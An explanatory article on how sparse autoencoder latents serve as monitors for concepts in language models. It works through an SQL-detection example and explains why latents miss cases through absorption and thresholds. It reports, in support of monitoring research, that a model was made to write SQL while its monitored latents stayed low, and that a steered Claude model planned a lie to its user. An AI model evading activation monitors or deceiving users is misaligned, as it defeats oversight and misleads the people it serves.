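# Sparse autoencoder latents as monitors for concepts in language models, and how far they can be relied on

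## What a sparse autoencoder latent is and how a monitor reads it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Each entry in the list is a latent. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, an error in a piece of code or a scam email, which makes them candidates for monitoring. If a latent rises above zero whenever the model processes SQL, a developer can use it to detect SQL without training a classifier.

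Researchers developed SAEs to study how language models work, and their training doesn't reward them for detecting every instance of a concept. Developers therefore have to test case by case whether a latent works as a detector. Its usefulness as a monitor depends heavily on what a developer can conclude when it stays at zero.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) called the residual stream, which each layer updates in turn. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the residual stream at any layer as containing all of the model's work on that token so far. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, written h.

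The usual hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in activation space rather than to single entries of h, which rarely mean anything on their own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation as a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W₁ is the direction for the first concept and x₁ is how strongly that concept is present.

This runs into a problem because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, and a language model handles far more concepts than its activations have entries. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network kept only the two most important features when all of them were present most of the time. When each feature was rare, it also represented extra features along overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

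When concepts' directions overlap, reading along one direction also picks up a bit of every overlapping concept that is present, which is called interference. Interference is tolerable when concepts are rare. Suppose two concepts share a single dimension and point opposite ways, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If both are rare, they seldom occur together, so a nonlinear decoder that assigns positive values to the first concept and negative values to the second will almost always be right. A purely linear decoder can't do this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for two features in one dimension, the nonlinear decoder's explained variance approaches 100% as the features get rarer, while the best linear decoder's stays at 50%. More generally, a single linear map that recovers every combination of concepts needs a width close to the square of the number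 present at once, while a method that searches for a sparse explanation can work with a width roughly proportional to that number. This difference is the theoretical reason to look for sparse codes inside a model.

### Encoder, decoder and threshold

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into latent strengths:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The decoder turns the strengths back into an activation:

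ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc has one row per latent, and multiplying a row by h measures how far h points in that row's direction. The bias b_enc shifts the result, and the activation function σ sets most results to zero. A latent fires on a token when its entry in z is above zero. The rebuilt activation ĥ is the sum of each firing latent's entry in z times its column of W_dec, plus the bias b_dec. The list z is much longer than h, often by a factor of hundreds.

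To train the SAE, developers run the language model over a large body of text, collect its activations and adjust the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that without this penalty, an SAE could simply memorise its training data without separating out any features. Training uses no human labels.

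SAE developers mostly use one of three functions for σ, and the choice affects what a zero means. ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Early SAEs combined it with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent strengths. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this penalty shrinks all positive values toward zero, because it depends on how strong the active latents are as well as how many there are. ReLU also lets weak noise through. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe a latent whose value before σ is high when its concept is present and low, though not always negative, when the concept is absent. ReLU passes on the low positive values as false alarms. Lowering the bias removes them, but it also reduces every true signal by the same amount.

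Their remedy is JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold θ. Values below θ become zero and values above it pass through unchanged.

TopK, the activation function that Gao and colleagues use, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The developer fixes the number of active latents directly, and the training objective needs no sparsity penalty. TopK complicates monitoring, however, because a latent with the same value can be active on one token and set to zero on another where k other latents have higher values. It also keeps k latents active even on tokens that carry little information. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant in which the number of active latents varies from token to token.

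In a small example, the activation has two entries, h = (1.4, 0.3). The SAE has three latents, zero biases and a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 for every latent.

| Latent | Encoder row | Value before σ | After JumpReLU | After plain ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −1.7 | 0 | 0 |

Under JumpReLU, only latent 1 is active. If its decoder direction is (1, 0), the reconstruction is ĥ = (1.4, 0). The language model still computes with the full h, including the 0.3, but the 0.3 is missing from z and appears only in the reconstruction error, (0, 0.3). If that second entry carried the concept someone wanted to detect, a monitor on latent 2 would miss it.

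Training can produce this outcome. Suppose latent 2 has the decoder direction (0, 1) and the sparsity penalty adds λ to the loss for each active latent. Activating latent 2 would reduce the squared error by 0.09 but add λ, so the loss is lower with latent 2 inactive whenever λ is above 0.09. The same tradeoff sets the thresholds in real SAEs. In the derivation by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, training moves each threshold toward the point where one more borderline activation would, on average, reduce the reconstruction error by as much as it increases the sparsity penalty. This calculation doesn't include missed detections.

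Real SAEs make substantial reconstruction errors. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE they had trained, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that the error is not just noise, because a simple linear rule can predict much of its direction and size from the original activation.

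### From Claude 3 Sonnet to public sets of latents

Early SAEs worked on small models, and it was unclear whether the method would carry over to large ones. In May 2024 a team at Anthropic settled that question. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized production model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On an average token fewer than 300 latents fired, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. (About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.)

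The latents that worked were often abstract. One fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on sentences about the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE had trained only on text.

Coverage was patchier. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept got a latent depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training data. The team estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would get its own latent only in an SAE with roughly a billion working latents. A rare and dangerous concept may therefore have no latent to monitor. A combination of latents can still identify a concept that lacks its own. For example, latents for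 "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City.

Templeton and colleagues also found latents for deception, secrecy, power-seeking and biological weapons, and they warned against over-interpreting them. A model may know about lies, or be able to lie, without lying. For the latent they called "biding time / hiding strength", the texts that activated it most strongly look like film dialogue and adventure fiction. Other latents responded both to code with security holes and to abstract discussion of security holes. An alarm from a latent about lying may therefore mean only that the model is processing fiction that involves lying.

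Their interventions give stronger evidence of a different kind. When they forced the secrecy latent to five times its highest observed value, Claude used its scratchpad to plan a lie to the user. This shows that raising the latent's activation can change behaviour, but not that the latent accompanies a lie when it fires at its ordinary strength.

Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, and researchers elsewhere have mostly needed SAEs for open models. One current public set, Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers Google's open Gemma 3 models in every size from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The SAEs use JumpReLU and have from about 16,000 to a million latents, with targets of between 10 and 150 active latents per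 token (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, 2025).

The release includes versions that the team tuned further on chat data. Any difference between the data used to build a monitor and the data it is used on is a distribution shift, and chat is a common one. For example, the training data for the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs contained no chat-formatted text. McDougall and colleagues write that the field has no agreed measure of a good SAE, and that an SAE can entirely miss concepts that a wider one captures.

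### Where labels come from

Training an SAE produces a list of numbered directions without names. The simplest way to name a latent, as Shu and colleagues describe it, is to run a large body of text through the model, keep the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and summarise what they have in common. With millions of latents, this is too much reading for people, so a language model does it.

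Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for explaining latents. They recorded how strongly each latent fired over 10 million tokens of web text. For each latent, they showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the latent fired, with the firing tokens marked, and asked for a short explanation. They then gave a language model the explanation and a mixture of excerpts, and asked it to pick out the ones where the latent fires. They estimated that explaining a million latents costs $200. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, scores labels in much the same way. Its test for each latent contains ten random passages, two of those where the latent fires most strongly, and two sampled in proportion to firing strength. The label's score is the accuracy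 of the model's guesses.

A high score means that the label helps to distinguish passages where the latent fires most strongly from random text, which is a fairly easy test. Gao and colleagues discuss a case from earlier work in which a unit fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score because it fits the passages where the unit fires. A developer who relied on this label would have a monitor for "stop" that missed most uses of the word.

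Choosing the excerpts differently changes the problem but does not remove it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels made only from the passages that activate a latent most strongly are concise and accurate about those passages, but "fail to capture the whole distribution". Labels made from excerpts across the full range of activation strengths can be too broad to be informative.

Researchers who label latents have mostly checked the easier of two things, which is whether the concept is present when the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity. They had Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand firings for each of four hand-picked latents, on a scale from 0 (the concept is irrelevant to the passage) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Strong firings nearly always fitted the label, but weak ones fitted it less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent also fired weakly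 on other San Francisco landmarks.

A monitor depends at least as much on the converse, that the latent fires when the concept is present. The Anthropic team acknowledged that it had little evidence of this beyond spot checks.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured a latent's sensitivity by having a language model write ten new passages like those on which the latent fires, then counting how many of the new ones also made it fire. Their main test used a million-latent SAE from the first Gemma Scope. Of 1,347 latents with very good label scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation of the originals does not explain these low rates. In a blind comparison, human judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to trigger the latent as indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for passages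 on which the latent does fire.

About 6% of the well-labelled latents were poor detectors of their own concept. The true share could be higher, because the test had to exclude rare latents and any that stopped firing on shortened excerpts, which removed most of the sample. Bigger SAEs did worse: average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent fires instead.

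### Three ways to build the monitor

A developer with a trained SAE can read a concept from it in two ways, and can also skip the SAE altogether.

In the most direct kind of monitor, the developer searches the latents' labels for the concept, picks one or a few latents, and raises an alarm when any of them exceeds a set value. This method needs few or no examples, and a reviewer can look up what set off the alarm. But if a label doesn't accurately describe what its latent does, the monitor won't track the intended concept accurately either.

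A probe is a small classifier, usually a weighted sum with a cut-off, that the developer trains on examples with and without the concept. A latent probe takes the entries of z as inputs, so it can use many latents at once. If one latent misses some cases that a neighbouring latent detects, training can put weight on both. The weights can still be interpreted to some extent, because each belongs to a labelled latent.

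An activation probe applies the same kind of classifier to h itself. It also needs labelled examples, and its weights form a single direction with no named components, but it has access to everything in the activation, including what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

In the worked example, suppose the concept lies along the second entry of h, at strength 0.3. A monitor on latent 2 gets zero. A latent probe gets (1.4, 0, 0), which also omits the 0.3, so it can detect the concept only if latent 1 happens to correlate with it. An activation probe with weights (0, 1) reads 0.3. A monitor can also read a latent before applying σ, in which case latent 2 gives 0.3 as well. Gao and colleagues read latents this way when they searched their SAEs for 61 known concepts by fitting a one-input probe to every latent and keeping the best.

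Activation probes can also be unreliable, because a direction learned from a handful of examples can be a poor one. In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues built directions from the same few examples that had led them to a latent, and could not make sense of the passages that activated those directions. They limited this finding to cases with few examples. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared the approaches in experiments where the true concepts were known in advance, and found that probes on SAE latents did no better than probes on raw activations, because many directions in the SAE's dictionary pointed the wrong way.

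All three monitors can show that a concept can be read from the activation, but not that the network uses it. For this reason, Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom when they rank claims about a concept inside a network by strength. To show that the network uses the concept, researchers must intervene and measure a change in behaviour.

### Scoring a text and scoring a monitor

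A latent has a value for every token, but a monitor usually has to judge a whole text. Max-pooling gives the text a single score by keeping only the latent's highest value. If a latent's values over five tokens are 0, 0, 2.1, 0 and 0.4, the max-pooled score is 2.1. The average is 0.5, and it would fall further if more zeros followed, so max-pooling suits concepts that appear in a single phrase. However, longer texts give a latent more chances to fire wrongly. If it does so on one token in a thousand, independently each time, it will flag about 10% of harmless texts of 100 tokens and 63% of harmless texts of 1,000 tokens. In practice, false activations cluster, so the true rates would be lower, but they would still rise with length.

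Recall is the share of true cases that a monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of other cases that it flags. If 10 texts contain SQL and 100 don't, a monitor that flags 8 of the first group and 5 of the second has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%.

How useful such a monitor is depends on how common the concept is. Suppose only one text in a thousand contains SQL. Out of 100,000 texts, the monitor would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 4,995, so more than 98% of its alarms would be false. Monitors for rare events need false positive rates far below 5%, and you can conclude little from recall without knowing the false positive rate.

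Both numbers change with the cut-off for an alarm. AUROC summarizes performance over all cut-offs. It is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random other case, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if three true cases score 2.1, 0.9 and 0, and three other cases score 1.2, 0 and 0, the true case scores higher in five of the nine pairs and ties in two, so the AUROC is (5 + 2 × 0.5) / 9, or about 0.67.

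Sparse latents produce many ties. If a latent fires on 80% of true cases and never on anything else, its AUROC is 0.8 plus half of the remaining 0.2, or 0.9, which many people would accept for a classifier. But the missed 20% all score exactly zero, as does every harmless text, so the only cut-off that catches them also flags everything else. An activation probe with the same AUROC usually gives each text a different score, so its developer can lower the cut-off to catch more true cases, though this also causes more false alarms.

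## Building a monitor for SQL code

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. For example, the query `SELECT salary FROM employees` lists the salary of every employee. SQL is a convenient first target for a monitor because people seldom disagree about whether a text contains it. A parser (a program that checks text against a language's grammar) can also settle most doubtful cases, whereas no such program exists for a concept like deception.

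Running a query also shows whether it works. Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), in *TinySQL*, chose SQL for interpretability research partly because each request has a single answer, which makes SQL easier to grade than code in general. The BIRD benchmark, as *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes it, runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database, and counts the model's query as correct if both return the same set of rows. This comparison can count a wrong query as correct, because two queries can return identical rows from one database and still mean different things (*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, 2026). For example, "salary above 50,000" and "salary of at least 50,000" return the same rows unless someone earns exactly 50,000.

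The monitor should flag broken queries too, because they are still SQL. Whether a query works matters more when the monitor misses it. If a latent stays at zero while the model writes a working query, the developer can rule out the possibility that the output only looked like SQL.

### Defining the target and collecting texts

The monitor should detect SQL that the model writes, including queries embedded in another language, such as in a Python string. It should not flag an explanation of how databases store records or a query in the user's prompt. The developer has to settle such cases first, because a latent that fires on every mention of databases would suit a monitor for the topic but not one for the code.

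Examples of SQL are easy to find. Spider, WikiSQL and BIRD are public collections of questions paired with queries, and TinySQL adds nine synthetic sets of 100,000 examples each. Some of the TinySQL sets follow rigid templates, so a monitor built only on those could detect the template rather than SQL.

The non-SQL texts should include other code. If every SQL text is a chat reply with a code block and every other text is a newspaper article, a latent for code blocks will look like an excellent SQL detector. The non-SQL texts should also include hard negatives, which resemble the concept without containing it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, used a language model to produce them. The model looked for words related to each concept that also have an unrelated meaning, then wrote texts that used the unrelated meaning. For SQL, this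 would produce texts about restaurant tables and people who join clubs. Prose about databases is probably a harder test.

The developer then divides the texts into one part for choosing latents, one for setting the threshold and one for the final test. A random split can put near-copies of the same query in more than one part. BIRD avoids this by using different databases for training and testing.

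### Searching for SQL latents

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for every layer of two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Newer sets exist, including Gemma Scope 2 and Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs*, but much of the published testing uses the 2024 set.

Most of the 2024 SAEs were trained on the base models, before chat training. Lieberum and colleagues tested them on the chat-tuned 9B model. Replacing its activations with the base SAEs' reconstructions harmed its predictions only slightly more than using reconstructions from SAEs trained on the chat model. The base SAEs compared less favourably on reconstruction error. The team speculates that chat training adds some new features that have little effect on predicting the next token. A developer monitoring a chat model can start with the base SAEs but should test them on chat replies.

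The latents are in the catalogue of Neuronpedia, which Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes as an open source platform for interpretability research. Each latent has a page with automatic labels, statistics and a box for testing it on new text. A search for SQL turns up entries like these:

| Model and layer | Entry | First label | Tokens it promotes | Share of tokens on which it fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
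| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | latent 200 | mentions of SQL-related terms and commands | sql, SQL, Sql | 0.037% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 9 | latent 586 | database and SQL query operations | fetchone, ExecuteReader | 0.114% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | latent 6263 | queries and syntax related to SQL database manipulation | table, SQL, where | 0.860% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 39 | latent 2914 | SQL-related keywords essential for executing database queries | query, sql | 0.535% |
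| Gemma 2 9B chat, layer 9 | latent 6906 | references to SQL code and related components | sql, SqlClient, mysql | 0.062% |

The two latents behave differently despite their similar labels. In Gemma 2 2B, the layer 18 latent fires on 23 times as many tokens as the layer 4 latent, on samples from the same dataset. The layer 4 latent mostly makes spellings of "sql" more likely as the next token. If it also responds mainly to the language's name, it detects mentions of SQL and could miss code such as `SELECT salary FROM employees`, which doesn't contain the name. The layer 18 latent seems closer to a detector of SQL code, but one of its other labels is "sql select statements". If that label is accurate, the latent may miss commands that insert or delete records.

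These are guesses, and promoted tokens are weak evidence for them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptions of what makes a latent fire from descriptions of what it contributes to the output. Promoted tokens describe the latent's contribution to the output, but a monitor depends on what makes the latent fire.

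Wu and colleagues measured how much a developer loses by trusting labels. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels and tested the latent that carried each label. The mean AUROC was 0.695. When they instead chose the latent that best separated 144 labelled examples of each concept, it rose to 0.917. They attribute the poor result for labels partly to the labelling process, which tends to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. (A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, scored 0.914. A developer should check that a SQL monitor beats a keyword search before paying to run it.)

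With labelled texts, the developer can rank every latent without reading any labels. *SAEBench* does this by difference in mean activation:

d_j = (mean of z_j on SQL texts) − (mean of z_j on other texts)

Here z_j is the strength of latent j. A latent with a large difference can still be a poor detector, because latents vary in scale. Suppose latent A averages 6 on SQL texts and 4 on other texts, while latent B averages 1 on SQL texts and never fires on other texts. A's difference is larger (2 against 1), but B gives no false alarms. Ranking by AUROC, as Wu and colleagues did, avoids this problem because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

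Whichever measure the developer uses, some latents will do well by luck. If each latent fired at random on half of all texts, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing on all of five SQL texts and none of five others. An SAE with 16,384 such latents would contain about 16 that looked perfect. With ten texts of each kind, the expected number would fall to 1/64. Real latents don't fire at random, but the best of thousands will nearly always look better on the texts used to choose it than on new ones.

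### Checking candidates on fresh text

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a latent's label as a hypothesis. Selected examples on which the latent fires support the label only weakly. Correct predictions on unseen examples, both with and without the concept, are stronger evidence, and hard negatives and counterexamples are stronger still.

The developer can write pairs of texts that share vocabulary but in which only one text is SQL, such as `SELECT name FROM users` and "this query selects the name column from the users table". A latent that fires on both is detecting the topic rather than the code. The test texts should also include SQL with lower-case keywords, unusual table names and commands that create, update or delete records.

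If a concept has a short list of cases, a developer can test all of them. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, describes testing a latent that seemed to detect words starting with "z". Lin ran 427 such words from a Scrabble list through the model, and the latent fired on every one. Showing that it fires only on such words would also require testing words that start with other letters. SQL has infinitely many possible queries, so a developer can test every type of command but not every query.

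### Combining tokens, latents and layers

Max-pooling scores a text by a latent's highest value across its tokens, but the monitor has to skip certain tokens. Language models usually receive a special marker at the start of each text, and Lin warns that activations there can be high enough to obscure other results. Under max-pooling, the marker's value could set the score for every text. Lieberum and colleagues left the marker out when they trained their SAEs. For the SAEs they trained on the chat model, they also excluded the tokens that introduce the user's turn, because activations there are much larger than elsewhere.

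In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a different method on Gemma Scope latents. They added up each latent's values over the whole text, set the sum to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a classifier on the results. On tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and toxic language, this worked about as well as keeping the 20 or 50 strongest latents per token, and took less computation. In a SQL monitor, however, four stray firings at a strength of 0.3 would add up to 1.2 and count as much as a long query. A developer could instead require the latent to fire on, say, 5 of any 20 consecutive tokens. This would remove isolated false alarms but miss very short queries.

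Using several latents can raise recall. Suppose two latents each detect 90% of SQL texts and wrongly fire on 0.5% of others, and their errors are independent. A monitor that raises an alarm when either fires has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of about 1%. If both must fire, recall drops to 81% and false positives almost disappear. In practice, latents often fail on the same texts, so the gain in recall is smaller. Latents also differ in scale, so the developer should give each its own threshold or train a latent probe to weight them.

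Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs trained on nearby layers of the residual stream are highly similar, so combining SQL latents from neighbouring layers adds little independent evidence. Gallifant and colleagues got slightly better results from middle layers than from early or late ones. In the small models that Harrasse and colleagues trained to write SQL, early layers captured the intent of the request and later layers assembled the query. A latent from an early layer may therefore respond to a request for SQL even if the model then refuses.

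### Setting the threshold

One common rule is to choose the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct). *SynthSAEBench* (2026) applies this rule to probes on artificial data, trying 499 thresholds for each probe on a sample separate from the test data. But F1 depends on how common the concept is in the sample, so a threshold chosen on a sample that is half SQL will usually be too low for a model that rarely writes SQL.

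A developer can instead choose an acceptable false positive rate and set the threshold so that only this share of non-SQL texts scores above it. The measured recall can then depend heavily on the rate chosen. In an invented example, every SQL text scores between 3 and 5, while out of 1,000 non-SQL texts, 985 score below 3 and 15 score above 5. A false positive rate of 1% allows 10 false flags, so the threshold has to be above 5, where the monitor misses all the SQL. A rate of 2% allows 20 false flags, so the threshold can be lowered to 3, where the monitor catches every SQL text and raises 15 false flags. Recall rises from 0 to 100%, but the AUROC is 0.985 in both cases because the scores haven't changed.

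The developer should read those 15 texts. Some may contain SQL that a labeller overlooked, or all may share a feature that the monitor can exclude. Collecting more non-SQL texts would also help, because a false positive rate of 1% measured on 1,000 texts is based on only 10 false positives, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%.

A false positive rate of 1% may be too high, even if it is measured precisely. In a second invented example, one output in a thousand again contains SQL, but the monitor is better, with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Out of 100,000 outputs, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 that contain SQL. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 others, so fewer than 9% of its flags are correct. For half of them to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. At that rate, a test on 1,000 non-SQL texts would produce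 about one false flag, which is too few to measure the rate precisely.

For SQL, the developer can easily discard most of the false flags by running a parser on the 1,094 flagged outputs, although this won't recover the five outputs that the monitor missed. For concepts that no program can check, a person or another model has to review the flags.

Wu and colleagues also tested their detectors when the concept was rare, adding 3,600 negative examples so that only about 1% of the texts contained it. Latents chosen by label still performed poorly, and the ranking of the methods changed little.

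### Ordinary confusions

Code that uses a database can trigger a SQL monitor even if it contains no SQL. Latent 586 in the table has the label "database and SQL query operations", but it promotes `fetchone` and `ExecuteReader`, the names of functions that programs use to run queries or read the results. If it also fires on code that calls these functions, it will flag a Python script that loads its queries from a separate file. Some Python files do contain queries, inside strings, so if a developer uses Python files as non-SQL texts without checking them, the monitor's correct flags on those queries will count as errors.

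Someone who asks a model for a query usually includes a schema, which lists the tables and their columns. People often write the schema as `CREATE TABLE` commands, which are SQL, so a monitor that scores the whole conversation would flag it even if the model replied in plain English. Scoring only the tokens the model writes helps, but it doesn't fully separate the reply from the prompt, because the activations for those tokens also carry information from earlier text. Harrasse and colleagues found, for instance, that one of their models took table names from the schema as it wrote its queries. The non-SQL texts should therefore include conversations in which the user supplies a schema and the model answers in English, for example by saying which table holds the salaries.

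Bailey and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that a model could be made to write SQL while the SQL latents' activations stayed low, though its SQL was then wrong more often.

### Reading a silent latent

When a well-tested SQL latent fires, it gives evidence that the model is writing SQL. A developer can conclude from an inactive latent that there is no SQL only if the latent fires whenever there is SQL. It may not, either because of absorption or because the SAE spreads the concept over several latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that in either case an inactive latent doesn't show that the information is absent.

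In the second invented example, the monitor leaves 98,906 outputs unflagged, and only five of them (0.005%) contain SQL. The percentage is this low largely because only 0.1% of all outputs contained SQL. If half of them had, almost 5% of the outputs the same monitor left unflagged would contain SQL. Both percentages also assume that the 95% recall measured on test texts holds for everything the model writes later. The latent not firing can show on its own that an output contains no SQL only if SQL cannot occur without the latent firing, and a developer can't prove that by collecting more queries on which it fires.

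## Latents that miss part of their concept or change with wording

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, chose first letters as their test concept because they could list every token that starts with a given letter, which isn't possible for a concept like SQL queries. They could therefore count the tokens a latent missed and look for the cause.

### The first-letter experiment

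The team used Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Gemma usually answers correctly, so its activations must encode the letter somewhere. The team read the activations at the token "dog" and trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, keeping the rest for testing. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder row was closest in direction to the probe, which gave them 26 candidate detectors.

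No SAE matched the probes. In the sparsest SAEs, the chosen latents raised few false alarms but missed many words, and in the least sparse ones it was the other way round. The best setting also differed between letters. Rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest SAEs, while others did best with 30 to 50 active latents per token. (Latents do better against the model's own neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that SAEs separate concepts more cleanly than the neurons of Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1 do.)

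Latent 6510, in a layer 3 SAE with 59 active latents on an average token, seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In one prompt it fired on "snake", "soggy", "steam", "soccer" and "sax", but not on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of the word "short", including "SHORT", fired there instead.

The team checked whether latent 1085 was representing S in place of latent 6510. They compared each latent's decoder direction with the probe for S using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Latent 6510 scored 0.52 and latent 1085 only 0.12. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 does for other words.

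They also set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed everything in latent 1085 except the S direction, the effect disappeared. The model still represented the fact that "short" starts with S, but the SAE had encoded it in a latent for the word "short". They called this failure absorption.

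Neither the label of latent 6510 nor its strongest examples would reveal the gap.

### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the word starts with S, and the second is 1 if the word is "short". "Snake" is then (1, 0) and "short" is (1, 1). Here are two SAEs with two latents each, plain ReLU and no biases:

| SAE | Encoder rows | Decoder columns | Latents on "snake" | Latents on "short" |
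| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Absorbed | (1, −1) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

Both SAEs reconstruct both words perfectly. In the second SAE, latent 2 encodes both the S direction and the word "short", so latent 1 can stay at zero on that word.

Now suppose that 5 of every 100 S words are "short". Under an L1 penalty, the separate SAE pays 95 + 5 × 2 = 105, and the absorbed SAE pays 95 + 5 = 100. Since the reconstructions are equally good, training prefers the SAE with the gap. (Many SAEs keep every decoder column at length 1. Latent 2 would then fire at 1.41 to make up for its shorter column, which is still cheaper than two latents at 1.)

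Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty when a specific concept never occurs without a more general one. The penalty falls further as the specific latent absorbs more of the general concept, and the reduction is proportional to how often the specific concept occurs. Training favors absorption too in SAEs that limit the number of active latents directly, such as TopK SAEs, because absorption lets another latent be active instead. The team also found absorption in SAEs of this kind and in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

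This argument also applies to concepts unrelated to spelling. *SAEBench* gives the example that a pig is always a mammal. Likewise, every `INSERT` command is SQL, so an SAE with a latent for `INSERT` commands could reduce its sparsity penalty by not activating the general SQL latent on them.

Lowering the threshold doesn't always help. In the example, latent 1 in the absorbed SAE gives 0 before σ on both "short" (1 − 1 = 0) and "dog", which is (0, 0), so no threshold on latent 1 can tell the two apart. The monitor has to read latent 2 as well.

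### Weak firing and thresholds

In practice a concept is present more strongly in some texts than in others. Chanin and colleagues added this variation to an artificial dataset and trained an SAE on it. The latent for the general concept then behaved as follows:

| Strength of the general concept | Specific concept present? | General latent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | no | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | yes | 0.22 |
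| 0.90 | yes | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | yes | 0 |

They call this partial absorption. The specific latent always adds the two concepts in the same ratio, so the general latent fires weakly to make up any shortfall in the general concept, and doesn't fire when there is none. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.5 would miss all three lower rows. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch two of them.

The effect was milder when the specific concept sometimes occurred alone. In a version where it occurred alone 5% of the time, the general latent still fired at 0.67 when both concepts were present.

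An SAE's threshold can also remove a weak signal, even without absorption. In training, a BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens. In use, it applies one fixed threshold to every latent, chosen to give the right average number of active latents (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*). A latent that tends to fire weakly will lose more of its true cases to this threshold than one that fires strongly.

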